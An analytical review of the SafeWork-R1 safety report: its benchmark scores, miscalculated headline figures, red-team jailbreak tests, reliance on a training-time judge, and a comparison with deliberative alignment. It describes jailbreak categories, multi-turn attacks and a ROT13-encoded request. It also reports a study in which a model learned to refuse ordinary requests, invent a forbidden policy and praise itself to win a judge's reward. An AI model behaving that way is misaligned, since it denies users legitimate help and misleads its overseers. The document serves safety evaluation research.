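| MM-SafetyBench | 70.4 | 92.0 | +21.6 | +31% |
| MSSBench | 53.8 | 74.8 | +21.0 | +39% |
| SIUO | 38.2 | 90.5 | +52.3 | +137% |
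| XSTest, harmless questions | 91.2 | 99.2 | +8.0 | +9% |
| FLAMES | 39.1 | 65.3 | +26.2 | +67% |
| M³oralBench, judging | 58.4 | 68.1 | +9.7 | +17% |
| M³oralBench, classifying | 48.1 | 54.6 | +6.5 | +14% |
| M³oralBench, responding | 75.7 | 70.9 | −4.8 | −6% |

The average score on the four safety tests rose from 63.4 to 89.2. Refusing more often could not have produced this gain. A model that refused everything would score about 100 on MM-SafetyBench and SIUO, about 50 on MSSBench, where half of the situations are safe, and 0 on the harmless questions in XSTest. Its average would be 62.5, slightly below the base model's.

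MSSBench is the hardest of the four to pass by always responding the same way, because a model that always answers also gets about 50. The base model's 53.8 is barely higher. SafeWork-R1's 74.8 means it has learned to tell many of the situations apart, although it still gets a quarter of them wrong.

The XSTest result is good but not very informative. AIMS's *XSTest*, a page from a Stanford research group, describes the full set as 450 items that pair harmless questions with unsafe lookalikes, and marks it as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from better ones. The laboratory reports only the 250 harmless questions, and its scores correspond to 22 failures before training and 2 after. It counted any safe answer short of a full refusal as a pass, even if the answer helped only in part. The result shows that SafeWork-R1 does not reject questions merely for containing an alarming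 word, but subtler over-refusal could remain.

The scores also depend on who judged the answers. GPT-4o judged XSTest, and a scoring model made for FLAMES judged that test. M³oralBench needs no judge because a program can check multiple-choice answers. The laboratory doesn't name a judge for MM-SafetyBench, MSSBench and SIUO, which account for most of the safety gain. If it used its own safety verifier, as it did in the attack tests, SafeWork-R1 had already been trained to score well with that judge. The 52-point rise on SIUO is too large to be explained by a judge's ordinary mistakes, but part of the rise could come from mistakes that the model had learned to exploit.

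Some of the SafeWork-R1 team also helped make these tests. Chao Yang worked on MM-SafetyBench, and Yan Teng and Yixu Wang worked on FLAMES. The team therefore knew unusually well what kinds of answers score highly, though this is not improper, since both tests were public well before the project.

### General ability

The six ability tests mostly have answer keys, so the choice of judge matters less:

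- MMMU, by Xiang Yue and colleagues, has university-level questions with images from many subjects.
- MathVista, by Pan Lu and colleagues, tests mathematics that depends on pictures, such as diagrams and charts.
- OlympiadBench, by Chaoqun He and colleagues, has competition problems in mathematics and science, in English and Chinese.
- GPQA Diamond, by David Rein and colleagues, has graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web.
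- GAOKAO-MM, by Yi Zong and Xipeng Qiu, takes questions with images from the Chinese university entrance examination.
- IFEval, by Jeffrey Zhou and colleagues, tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

| Test | Before | After | Change in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 67.2 | 70.9 | +3.7 | +6% |
| MathVista | 74.8 | 76.1 | +1.3 | +2% |
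| OlympiadBench | 40.4 | 59.9 | +19.5 | +48% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5 | 59.6 | +9.1 | +18% |
| GAOKAO-MM | 73.1 | 78.2 | +5.1 | +7% |
| IFEval | 86.3 | 74.9 | −11.4 | −13% |

The laboratory averages the first five benchmarks and reports a rise from 61.2 to 68.9, or 7.7 points. Half of that rise comes from OlympiadBench, and scores on the other four rose by 4.8 points on average. The gain on MathVista is small enough to be chance. This pattern fits a model that has learned to reason at length, because competition problems need many steps and a question about a chart may need only one or two.

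### What got worse

The laboratory's average leaves out IFEval, which would lower the average gain from 7.7 points to about 4.6. The base model failed 13.7% of the IFEval test and SafeWork-R1 failed 25.1%, so the failures nearly doubled. This loss of 11.4 points is larger than any of the gains except the one on OlympiadBench. The laboratory gives both IFEval scores in a sentence below its results table but says they indicate "no significant drop" in instruction following. The model card for *SafeWork-R1* repeats the tables of safety, value and general scores but omits IFEval.

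This loss may not be a safety tax, because reasoning training alone can cause a similar drop. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives scores for several DeepSeek models on IFEval, a test of instruction following. The base model scored 58.6, and R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from it by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, scored 46.6. The finished DeepSeek-R1, which had broader training, scored 83.3, close to the 86.1 of DeepSeek's ordinary chat model.

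Safety training could still have contributed. SafeWork-R1 tends to add warnings, and an unrequested warning can break a word limit or a required format. Sorting its IFEval failures by instruction type would show whether this happens often.

The other drop was from 75.7 to 70.9, on the part of M³oralBench about choosing a response to a moral situation. The laboratory discusses the gains in judging and classifying but not this drop, which is awkward because the value verifier was supposed to reward constructive responses as well as correct verdicts. The average across M³oralBench's three parts rose by only 3.8 points, so most of the improvement on the value benchmarks comes from FLAMES.

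### Rebuilding the headline percentages

The laboratory does not explain how it calculated the relative gain of 46.54% in its abstract, but the published scores allow several attempts:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Relative gain in the average of the four safety tests | 40.7% |
| Average of the relative gains on the four safety tests | 53.8% |
| The same, with FLAMES and M³oralBench as a fifth and sixth test | 48.1% |
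| The same, with each part of M³oralBench as a separate test | 38.3% |
| Published figure | 46.54% |

The six-test version comes closest, but it is still 1.6 points too high, and rounding in the published scores explains only a small part of that. The mismatch is minor, but it means nobody can reproduce the project's best-known number from its tables. The laboratory may have used a slightly different set of tests or earlier scores.

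A larger problem is that the figure depends heavily on SIUO, which accounts for nearly half of the total in the six-test version. Without SIUO, the average relative gain would be about 30%. SIUO has such a large effect partly because the base model scored only 38.2 on it. If the base model had scored 70, the same final score of 90.5 would have been a relative gain of 29% instead of 137%.

Relative gains also understate improvement on tests where the starting score was high. On XSTest, the model went from 22 failures to 2, a 91% reduction, but its relative gain was only 9%. For safety, the share of failures removed is often more useful. Training removed about 73% of the failures on MM-SafetyBench, 85% on SIUO, 45% on MSSBench and 43% on FLAMES. These figures are easier to interpret than 46.54%, and they make the model look better on some tests and worse on others.

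The general gain of 13.45% is supposed to cover seven benchmarks, but the laboratory's tables give no score for the seventh, MM-IFEval, which tests instruction following with images. The average relative gain is 16.1% on the five tests in the main table and 11.2% with IFEval included. For all seven to average 13.45%, the MM-IFEval score would have to have risen by about 27%. That is possible but would be surprising, because the score on IFEval, which tests a similar skill without images, fell by 13%.

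### How it compared with commercial models in mid-2025

The laboratory ran the same tests on four commercial models. The table gives their averages on the four safety tests, the three parts of M³oralBench and the five ability tests, along with their scores on FLAMES.

| Model | Safety | FLAMES | M³oralBench | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeWork-R1 | 89.2 | 65.3 | 64.5 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.1 | 33.3 | 66.3 | 64.6 |
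| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.6 | 16.8 | 74.3 | 84.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 75.3 | 38.1 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o | 68.7 | 36.6 | 72.7 | 49.3 |

SafeWork-R1 had the best safety average, though GPT-4.1 did slightly better on SIUO, with 92.9. SafeWork-R1's lead in values depends on FLAMES alone, since all four commercial models beat it on M³oralBench. The gap on FLAMES is hard to interpret, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's 16.8 could mean that it answers these questions poorly or that the FLAMES scoring model rarely accepts its way of answering. SafeWork-R1's training also targeted these kinds of risk, so it should beat general models at handling them.

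The laboratory also publishes an average for values, which for SafeWork-R1 is the midpoint between its FLAMES and M³oralBench scores. The commercial models' published averages do not match the midpoints of their scores. For example, GPT-4.1 has a published average of 53.0 but a midpoint of 49.8, and Claude Opus 4 has a published average of 52.2 but a midpoint of 55.4. SafeWork-R1 ranks first whether the published averages or the midpoints are used.

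These comparisons reflect the models available in the spring and summer of 2025. The laboratory tested the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, the May 2025 version of Claude Opus 4 and a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the results don't show how SafeWork-R1 compares with later models. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, published in November 2025, reports that Alibaba's newer medium-sized model, with 32 billion parameters, had already overtaken SafeWork-R1's starting point, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, on reasoning tasks.

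### The three sister models

Two of the three sister models accept images and were tested on the same benchmarks as SafeWork-R1. Each pair of figures lists the base model's score first.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-78B |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 50.1 → 88.3 | 71.0 → 88.6 |
| MSSBench | 51.7 → 65.1 | 52.8 → 75.4 |
| SIUO | 30.8 → 84.2 | 44.2 → 86.3 |
| XSTest, harmless questions | 96.8 → 98.8 | 100.0 → 98.8 |
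| FLAMES | 32.4 → 65.1 | 32.3 → 57.8 |
| M³oralBench | 51.1 → 60.5 | 68.2 → 72.0 |
| MMMU | 49.6 → 55.9 | 67.3 → 67.7 |
| MathVista | 66.2 → 71.2 | 74.3 → 74.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 23.2 → 27.5 | 44.6 → 52.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30.3 → 30.3 | 48.5 → 57.1 |
| GAOKAO-MM | 51.2 → 76.2 | 69.7 → 71.8 |

The safety gains are large in both models. After training, the small one is almost as safe as models ten times its size on several tests, despite having much weaker general knowledge. It scores 30.3 on GPQA Diamond, a four-option test on which guessing would give about 25, yet its FLAMES score is almost the same as SafeWork-R1's. On MSSBench, which requires interpreting what is happening in a picture, it remains about ten points behind the large models. General ability seems to matter for some kinds of safety and hardly at all for others.

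The results for the 7B model contain two errors. The laboratory gives its gain on MSSBench as 23.4 points, but the two scores differ by 13.4. On GAOKAO-MM, the table gives a gain of 25.0 points and the text gives 15.0. The lower figure is more plausible, because a gain of 25.0 would bring the 7B model to 76.2, above the untrained 72B model's 73.1, although it scores well below that model on every other ability test. A gain of 15.0 would bring it to 66.2. The text also understates the InternVL3 model's gain on GPQA Diamond, giving it as 0.9 points when the scores in the table rise by 8.6.

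The third sister model is the most relevant to whether safety and ability support each other. The laboratory trained it from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which could already reason at length. It accepts only text, so most of its tests were different. HarmBench, StrongReject and Do-Not-Answer contain requests that a model should refuse. Math-500 and AIME 2024 test mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and LiveBench covers several subjects.

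| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (lower is better) | 21.8 | 0.5 |
| StrongReject (lower is better) | 62.0 | 0.2 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 69.5 | 99.3 |
| FLAMES | 31.6 | 72.2 |
| XSTest, harmless questions | 96.8 | 98.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 58.1 |
| Math-500 | 93.2 | 91.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 67.1 | 74.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 41.9 | 50.5 |
| LiveBench | 40.0 | 48.0 |

The harm score on StrongReject fell from 62.0 to 0.2. The base model's strong reasoning had not made it safe, but the later training did. Scores fell slightly on two tests of ability, by two questions out of 198 on GPQA Diamond and seven out of 500 on Math-500. AIME rose by 7.1 points, or about two problems out of 30, and the gains in programming and on LiveBench were slightly larger. If training the model to refuse almost every harmful request weakened its reasoning, other training more than made up for the loss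 on three of the five tests.

### Lower starting scores than the developers reported

Some of the ability gains depend on starting scores that are lower than the ones the base models' developers published. Alibaba's figures are in the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), and DeepSeek's are in *DeepSeek-R1*. *InternVL3* (2025) reports that InternVL3-78B scored over 72 on MMMU and close to 79 on MathVista, and the paper on its successor, *InternVL3.5* (2025), gives the exact scores.

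| Base model and test | Base, according to its developer | Base, according to the laboratory | After SafeLadder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, MMMU | 70.2 | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMMU | 58.6 | 49.6 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MathVista | 68.2 | 66.2 | 71.2 |
| InternVL3-78B, MMMU | 72.2 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| InternVL3-78B, MathVista | 79.0 | 74.3 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek 70B, GPQA Diamond | 65.2 | 59.1 | 58.1 |
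| DeepSeek 70B, Math-500 | 94.5 | 93.2 | 91.8 |
| DeepSeek 70B, AIME 2024 | 70.0 | 67.1 | 74.2 |
| DeepSeek 70B, LiveCodeBench | 57.5 | 41.9 | 50.5 |

Seven of these nine results are gains when measured against the laboratory's own starting scores, but only three are gains when measured against the developers' scores. SafeWork-R1's gain on MMMU shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.7, and the 7B model's gain of 6.3 becomes a loss of 2.7. LiveCodeBench is the weakest example because its makers keep adding problems, so the two starting scores may come from different sets of questions.

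The laboratory's gains may still be real. Scores depend heavily on how the test is run, so a fair comparison tests both models under the same conditions. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much such details can change the scores of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Using a different version of the AIME problems changed results by up to 3.9 points. Changing the order of the options in GPQA Diamond, or the position of the correct one, usually changed them by more than 5 points. When they repeated a test with identical settings and averaged 64 attempts at each question, the results differed by at most 1.4 points.

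A low starting score doesn't distort the comparison if the same test conditions lower the final score equally. But a strict length limit or an unfamiliar answer format could lower the base model's score more than that of a model the laboratory had just trained on its own format. The laboratory does not describe its settings for the general benchmarks in enough detail to rule this out.

The laboratory may not have tested the base model on every benchmark itself. Its starting scores for Qwen2.5-VL-72B on MathVista and IFEval, 74.8 and 86.3, are exactly those in the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*. The match could be chance, or the laboratory could have copied the scores. If it copied the IFEval score, some of the fall on that test might be due to a difference in how the two models were tested. For instance, many answers would break their word limits if the reasoning trace were counted as part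 of the answer.

Zhu and colleagues also recommend giving an uncertainty range with each score, which the laboratory does not do. All eight of its GPQA Diamond scores for the four models and their bases correspond to a whole number of questions out of 198, which suggests that each model answered each question only once. SafeWork-R1 went from 100 correct answers to 118. A difference of that size between two single attempts could occasionally arise by chance, but the gain is more convincing because the InternVL3 model's score rose by almost the same amount. The AIME scores must be averages of several attempts, since a single attempt at 30 problems cannot produce a score of 67.1 or 74.2.

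### Why both might have risen

Even if the gains are real, safety and ability may not have helped each other. Training that improved each one separately could have produced the same scores.

The ability may have come from the distilled reasoning traces in stage one. Such traces can have a very large effect. *DeepDistill* (2025) reports that a 72-billion-parameter model trained with supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning scored 65.7 on GPQA Diamond, six points above SafeWork-R1. In a direct comparison by DeepSeek, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 62.1 on the same test after distillation and 55.0 after large-scale reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, the scores were 72.6 and 47.0.

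Results from the sister models give this explanation some support. On GPQA Diamond, the only difficult reasoning test that all four models took, the two large models that received the laboratory's distilled traces gained 9.1 and 8.6 points. The DeepSeek model, which had already learned from such traces and skipped stage one, lost a point. The 7B model is an exception. It received the traces and gained nothing, but it may have been too small to benefit on questions this hard.

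Distillation cannot explain all of the gains, since the DeepSeek model still improved in competition mathematics and programming. The most likely cause of those improvements is more training on general problems, which M³-RL provides in both of its phases. DeepSeek used only supervised fine-tuning for its distilled models, and wrote in *DeepSeek-R1* that reinforcement learning "could substantially boost" their performance. SafeLadder added reinforcement learning, and three of the five scores rose. They might have risen even if the laboratory had left every safety question out of the training.

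Alternatively, safety training itself might improve reasoning. A model that learns to look for danger in a picture has to examine the picture carefully, which could also help it solve geometry problems. This is plausible, but none of the published scores isolates the effect. There is better evidence on whether ability improves safety, but it is mixed. The 7B model's weaker result on MSSBench suggests that ability helps, while the DeepSeek model's poor safety before training shows that ability alone is not enough.

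Four experiments would help to separate these explanations:

| Experiment | What it would tell | Does the laboratory report it? |
|---|---|---|
| The same recipe without safety and value data | Whether safety training raises or lowers ability | No |
| The same recipe without general data | Whether general training improves safety | No |
| Each stage alone, with scores in a table | Which stage produces which gain | Only in part |
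| Several runs of the full recipe | How much of each gain is luck | No |

The most important experiment would be to train a copy of the model without safety data. SafeWork-R1 averages 68.9 on the five ability tests. If the copy averaged 72, SafeLadder's safety training would have lowered the score by about three points, a loss hidden by the larger gain from other training. If the copy also averaged 68.9, safety training would have had no effect on the average. There would be evidence that safety training makes the model more capable only if the copy scored lower, say 66. The published rise from 61.2 to 68.9 is compatible with all three outcomes. For a fair comparison, the copy would need the same amount of training, with general questions in place of the safety questions.

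The laboratory's only evidence on the separate stages is a graph of successive versions and a comparison with and without the efficiency objective, and neither shows what a stage achieves alone. Among the sister models, the DeepSeek model made large safety gains without stage one, and the InternVL3 model apparently did so without the last two stages. M³-RL is therefore probably the source of most of the safety gain.

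The laboratory could run the missing experiments on the 7B model, which it has already put through all four stages. Repeating that run with and without the safety data would take far less compute than training several full copies of the 72B model, which the laboratory understandably did not do.

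## Attack tests and the study with human users

An attacker can respond to a refusal by disguising the request or working up to it over several messages, whereas benchmark questions stay the same. Shanghai AI Lab therefore also ran red-team tests, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses. In a separate study, people talked with SafeWork-R1 and four other models and rated them.

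### Attacks in one message and in several

For the single-turn tests, each with one prompt and one answer, the laboratory collected harmful behaviours based on content policies. It turned them into prompts, some with images, using about 30 fixed jailbreak methods and some automated ones. For the multi-turn tests, it simulated longer conversations modelled on four published attack methods. Dongrui Liu and Jing Shao, who both held leading roles in the SafeWork-R1 project, had helped develop one of the four. The laboratory does not say whether the training data contained similar conversations.

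*SafeWork-R1* groups the attacks by two weaknesses of safety training that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described in *Jailbroken* (2023). The first is competing objectives. Training teaches a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attack can make these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model can handle kinds of input that its safety training didn't cover, so it may understand a harmful request in an unusual form without recognising that it should refuse.

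The table gives the harmless-response rate, the percentage of answers that the judge considered safe.

| Model | Single-turn: competing objectives | Single-turn: mismatched generalisation | Single-turn average | Multi-turn: competing objectives | Multi-turn: mismatched generalisation | Multi-turn average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeWork-R1 | 97.6 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 90.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.4 | 98.6 | 95.7 | 97.4 | 64.6 | 81.0 |
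| GPT-4o | 90.2 | 88.0 | 90.9 | 85.4 | 39.7 | 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76.2 | 75.9 | 79.4 | 82.1 | 39.1 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 61.0 | 67.8 | 81.3 | 42.0 | 61.6 |

Unlike the multi-turn averages, the single-turn averages are not the means of the two columns before them. For GPT-4o and the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the single-turn average is higher than both columns, so it cannot be a weighted average of them either. The laboratory does not explain the single-turn averages, which may include attacks that fit neither category or may contain an error.

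In single turns, 4.6% of SafeWork-R1's answers were harmful, compared with 20.6% of its base model's. In longer conversations, the shares were 9.8% and 39.4%.

The comparison with Claude is closer. The two models are level in single turns, and SafeWork-R1's nine-point lead in longer conversations comes entirely from attacks that exploit mismatched generalisation. Claude did better against attacks that exploit competing objectives. The laboratory used only four attack methods, divided between two columns, so a single method that happened to work well on Claude could explain much of the gap. It also tested weaker competing models here than on its benchmarks, where it used Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack tests therefore can't support the abstract's claim that SafeWork-R1 is safer than GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.

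The laboratory does not report how the models answered the same requests without a jailbreak. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with and without jailbreaks. Unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7% under attack, but three of the models gave fewer, possibly because they refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. SafeWork-R1 could have learned to do the same from the reworded harmful requests in its training, which would raise its harmless-response rate. To find out, the laboratory would need to disguise harmless requests in the same way and count the refusals. XSTest does not test this, because its questions contain alarming words but are not disguised.

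It is also unclear how many tries each attack had, which can matter a great deal. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2, an older model, 50 undisguised harmful requests. When the model answered each request once, a judge based on the language model Qwen3 found no harmful answers. When it answered each one 100 times, the judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, although some of the answers were incoherent or off the subject. A rate of 95.4% may therefore be much less reassuring if an attacker can repeat a request.

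### The same judge in training and testing

The laboratory judged answers in these tests with its own safety verifier, which had also supplied rewards during M³-RL and safe-and-efficient reinforcement learning. Unlike the other models, SafeWork-R1 had therefore spent much of its training learning to write answers that this verifier scores highly.

The laboratory's researchers read some of the dialogues and noticed the added warnings and the low harm scores for some harmful answers. The laboratory calls the low scores "an inherent limitation in the current verifier-based evaluation methodology". It does not say how many dialogues the researchers read or how many harmful answers the verifier missed.

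The verifier judged 9.8% of SafeWork-R1's multi-turn answers harmful, and 19.0% of Claude's. If it missed half of SafeWork-R1's harmful answers but none of Claude's, and raised no false alarms, the true rates would be 19.5% and 19.0%, and SafeWork-R1's lead would disappear. To cancel the improvement over the base model, the verifier's detection rate for SafeWork-R1's harmful answers would have to be only a quarter of its rate for the base model's. That is much less likely, so the improvement is probably real, even if its size is uncertain.

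Warnings could plausibly have this effect on a judge. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, showed 11 language models pairs of equally safe answers that were identical except that one began with an apology for not being able to respond. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always chose the apologetic answer as safer, and eight other judges also favoured it, most of them strongly. The effect was smaller when the judges compared answers from two different models, but an apology still moved the results by up to 15 points. Judges that agreed more with human raters were not necessarily harder to fool. These were general-purpose models comparing two answers, whereas the safety verifier had special training and labels one answer at a time, so it may be more resistant.

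Training against a judge can make such a weakness worse. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), from Meta and Yale, trained small models on one judge's scores and then had a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, score the results. When the training judge gave scores without reasoning first, most of the models eventually got its top score of 9, but by then the larger judge's scores had fallen. Bigger training judges only delayed the decline. These experiments concerned the general quality of answers, and the judge's score was the only reward. SafeWork-R1 also had other rewards, which may have limited the problem.

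### What other judges and human labels would add

Testing SafeWork-R1 with a second judge that was not used in training would show whether its scores depend on the verifier's particular mistakes. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had used Meta's Llama Guard to reward their model, so they added two judges from the StrongREJECT and HarmBench benchmarks for the final tests. The table shows the results for versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over plain harmful requests and seven kinds of attack. Higher scores are safer.

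| Judge | Original model | Fine-tuned version | Reinforcement-learning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, also used in training | 50.1 | 90.5 | 99.3 |
| StrongREJECT | 58.3 | 91.6 | 98.3 |
| HarmBench | 65.3 | 95.8 | 99.6 |

All three judges rank the versions in the same order, which is good evidence that the training worked. The gain from reinforcement learning over fine-tuning varies more, from 8.9 points with Llama Guard as the judge to 6.7 and 3.8 with the other two. Part of the 8.9 points may come from learning to produce answers that Llama Guard in particular rates highly, although scores from the HarmBench judge also had less room to improve. Cao and colleagues also tested their models on disguised harmless requests, the check for over-refusal that the SafeWork-R1 attack tests lack.

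A second judge has to be accurate. Nguyen and colleagues measured the success rate of a translation-based attack in two ways. A simple check for refusal phrases gave 96.0%, while the Qwen3 judge, which rated how specific and convincing the answers were, gave 2.7%. Many of the answers only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps an attacker. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges with human labels on 400 answers. The best judge, JADES, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time. It breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer deals with each. Judges that gave a single overall verdict agreed with the labels less often.

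Even a strong separate judge can share a weakness with the one used in training. When Liu and colleagues trained models against judges that reasoned before scoring, gpt-oss-120b gave the resulting models higher and higher ratings. The researchers discovered only by reading the answers that one of these models had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a policy that forbade them, and praise itself for refusing correctly. The same trick worked on GPT-4.1, which used a different scoring method and different questions.

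Collecting human labels need not take much work. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) also used language models for both the rewards and the final scores, but its three authors rated 150 answers themselves, without knowing which model had written them or how the judge model had rated them. The judge's ratings matched theirs almost as well as theirs matched one another's. However, it rated some kinds of answer as less harmful than they did, so they trusted its scores more for tracking changes than for absolute levels.

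When a model adds many warnings, the labels should also separate an answer's tone from its content. Maple and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 2 on how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and from 0 to 2 on how much it helps someone carry it out. In most categories, a 2 on either makes the answer a violation. An answer that condemned making chlorine gas and then explained how to do it would score 0 on the first and 2 on the second, and count as unsafe. The team used 859 human-labelled answers to choose and adjust its automated judges. When nine people labelled the same 40 answers, their agreement was high on the final verdict, at 0.88, but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two separate scores. Human judgement is therefore an imperfect standard too, but SafeWork-R1 did not train on these people's verdicts in these tests.

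### Conversations with 243 people

The laboratory recruited 243 people for its user study and kept 237 valid samples after cleaning the data. Participants talked with SafeWork-R1, its base model, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 in random order, so that no model would benefit from its position. The topics came from SIUO and M³oralBench and covered five areas of safety, such as self-harm and crime, and five areas of values, such as fairness and loyalty. Participants chose a case, took at least five turns with each model, and then filled in a questionnaire on how trustworthy, safe and informative they found it.

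The laboratory also analysed the models' replies with two programs. LIWC counts words in categories such as negative emotion, and Tendimensions looks for social qualities such as trust and support. The laboratory reports that SafeWork-R1 used more analytical language and expressed less negative emotion than the other models. Such software can measure these differences in style reasonably well.

The questionnaire results are harder to assess. The laboratory says that SafeWork-R1 was comparable to the leading models and better in some respects, but it gives no average ratings or margins of error in the text. It bases its claim that SafeWork-R1 reasons as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 on finding no significant differences between them. Imprecise measurements can also hide a real difference, and the margins of error would help readers judge whether that happened here. The laboratory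 does not say whether participants knew which model they were talking to. Participants also may not know whether the advice that followed a warning was dangerous, even if they can say whether the warning felt helpful.

### Answers within a second

The laboratory reports that SafeWork-R1 responded within one second, including thinking time, while the other leading models took at least three. It does not say how it measured this. If it timed complete responses, the figure is hard to believe. The shortened version of the snowboarding example that the laboratory prints has about 150 words of reasoning and answer, so a model would have to write more than 150 words a second to finish the full version in time.

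SafeWork-R1 also has the same design and size as Qwen2.5-VL-72B, so the two should write at about the same speed on the same hardware. SafeWork-R1 should then take longer to finish, because it writes a reasoning trace first. The laboratory may have measured the time until the first word appeared, or run SafeWork-R1 on faster or less busy machines than the commercial models used. In either case, the figure would reflect the test set-up and have little bearing on whether the model is an "efficient" thinker, as the laboratory calls it.

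### A model that never deceives

The study's boldest claim is that SafeWork-R1 "never" uses deceptive strategies, while the other models did so "unconsciously several times". The laboratory does not define deception, give the number of cases for each model or say who identified them. To call a statement deceptive, somebody has to know whether it is false or misleading, and usually also whether the speaker had reason to know better, and counting words cannot establish either. The word "unconsciously" is also confusing, because a model that misleads someone without any sign of knowing better may just have made a mistake. SafeWork-R1 makes such mistakes too, since 8% of its answers in the search tests were wrong but confident.

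Even a careful check that found no deception would not justify "never". If the laboratory had checked one conversation from each of 237 participants and found no deception, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.3%, or one conversation in 80, at the usual 95% confidence level. The topics also offered little incentive for deception. A proper test would put a model in a situation where misleading the user helps it reach a goal, and where the testers know what information the model has.

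The study could still help with the problem of the judge. If each valid sample is one participant who talked with all five models, the laboratory has at least 1,185 conversations about safety and values. Experts could label a few hundred of them for harmful content without knowing which model wrote each reply. Comparing their labels with the safety verifier's would show how many harmful answers the verifier misses, and whether it misses more of those from SafeWork-R1.

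## How the method differs from deliberative alignment

SafeWork-R1 learns the standards that its safety verifier applies only from the verifier's scores, without seeing them as text. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published seven months before the SafeWork-R1 report, teaches a model the text of its standards. OpenAI used the method for its o-series of reasoning models, which began with o1.

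### Learning the rules by heart

Melody Guan and colleagues developed the method, which OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) sets out in four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It adds written safety rules to prompts that raise a safety question, choosing the rules to suit the category of the request. A reasoning model works through them in its trace before it answers. A judge, which is another model with access to the rules, filters out the poor results.
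3. It deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining requests, traces and answers. The traces still refer to the rules, so the model learns to recall them.
4. It applies reinforcement learning. The model answers without the rules in its prompt, and the judge, which does have them, scores the answers.

In deliberative alignment, people write the rules but don't have to label reasoning traces or answers. OpenAI argues that earlier methods made models infer the standard from labelled examples, which takes a lot of data and leaves the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers poorly defined.

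In OpenAI's main example, a user asks o1 about taking payments that the police cannot trace. The request is written in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and comes with an instruction not to print the decoded text. In its reasoning trace, o1 decodes the message, identifies the user's attempt to trick it, recalls a rule against helping people break the law, and refuses.

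OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on resistance to jailbreaks (StrongREJECT, counting only the most effective tenth of the jailbreaks for each request) and over-refusal (XSTest). It reported that o1 gave fewer harmful answers and accepted more harmless requests. This was a strong result for 2024, but o1 differed from the other models in much more than its safety training. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *On Deliberative Alignment* that attackers had designed these jailbreaks for models without such training, so new ones might work better. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to their base models.

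### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI changed the method for GPT-5, two weeks after the SafeWork-R1 report came out. Until then, the judge had rewarded a model for choosing correctly between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could go wrong with two requests for the same electrical details about igniting firework material from a distance. o3 supplied the details when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it began "Tell me how to". In the first case, the published part of o3's trace treats the request as a technical problem and mentions no rule. Training on the rules did not prevent this, apparently because nothing in the wording triggered their use.

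Safe completions shift attention from what the user seems to want to what the answer contains. Fine-tuning teaches the model to choose among a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, two reward models each give a score between 0 and 1, and training uses the product:

r = h × s

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety. A serious breach of the rules gets s = 0, and a borderline one gets an intermediate score. An answer can get a high h by doing what the user asked or by suggesting a useful, safe alternative.

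Yuan and colleagues tested this on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT, using two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer when the user's intention was unclear and about equally safe otherwise. Its safe answers to malicious requests were also more helpful, by over a point on a four-point scale. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor.

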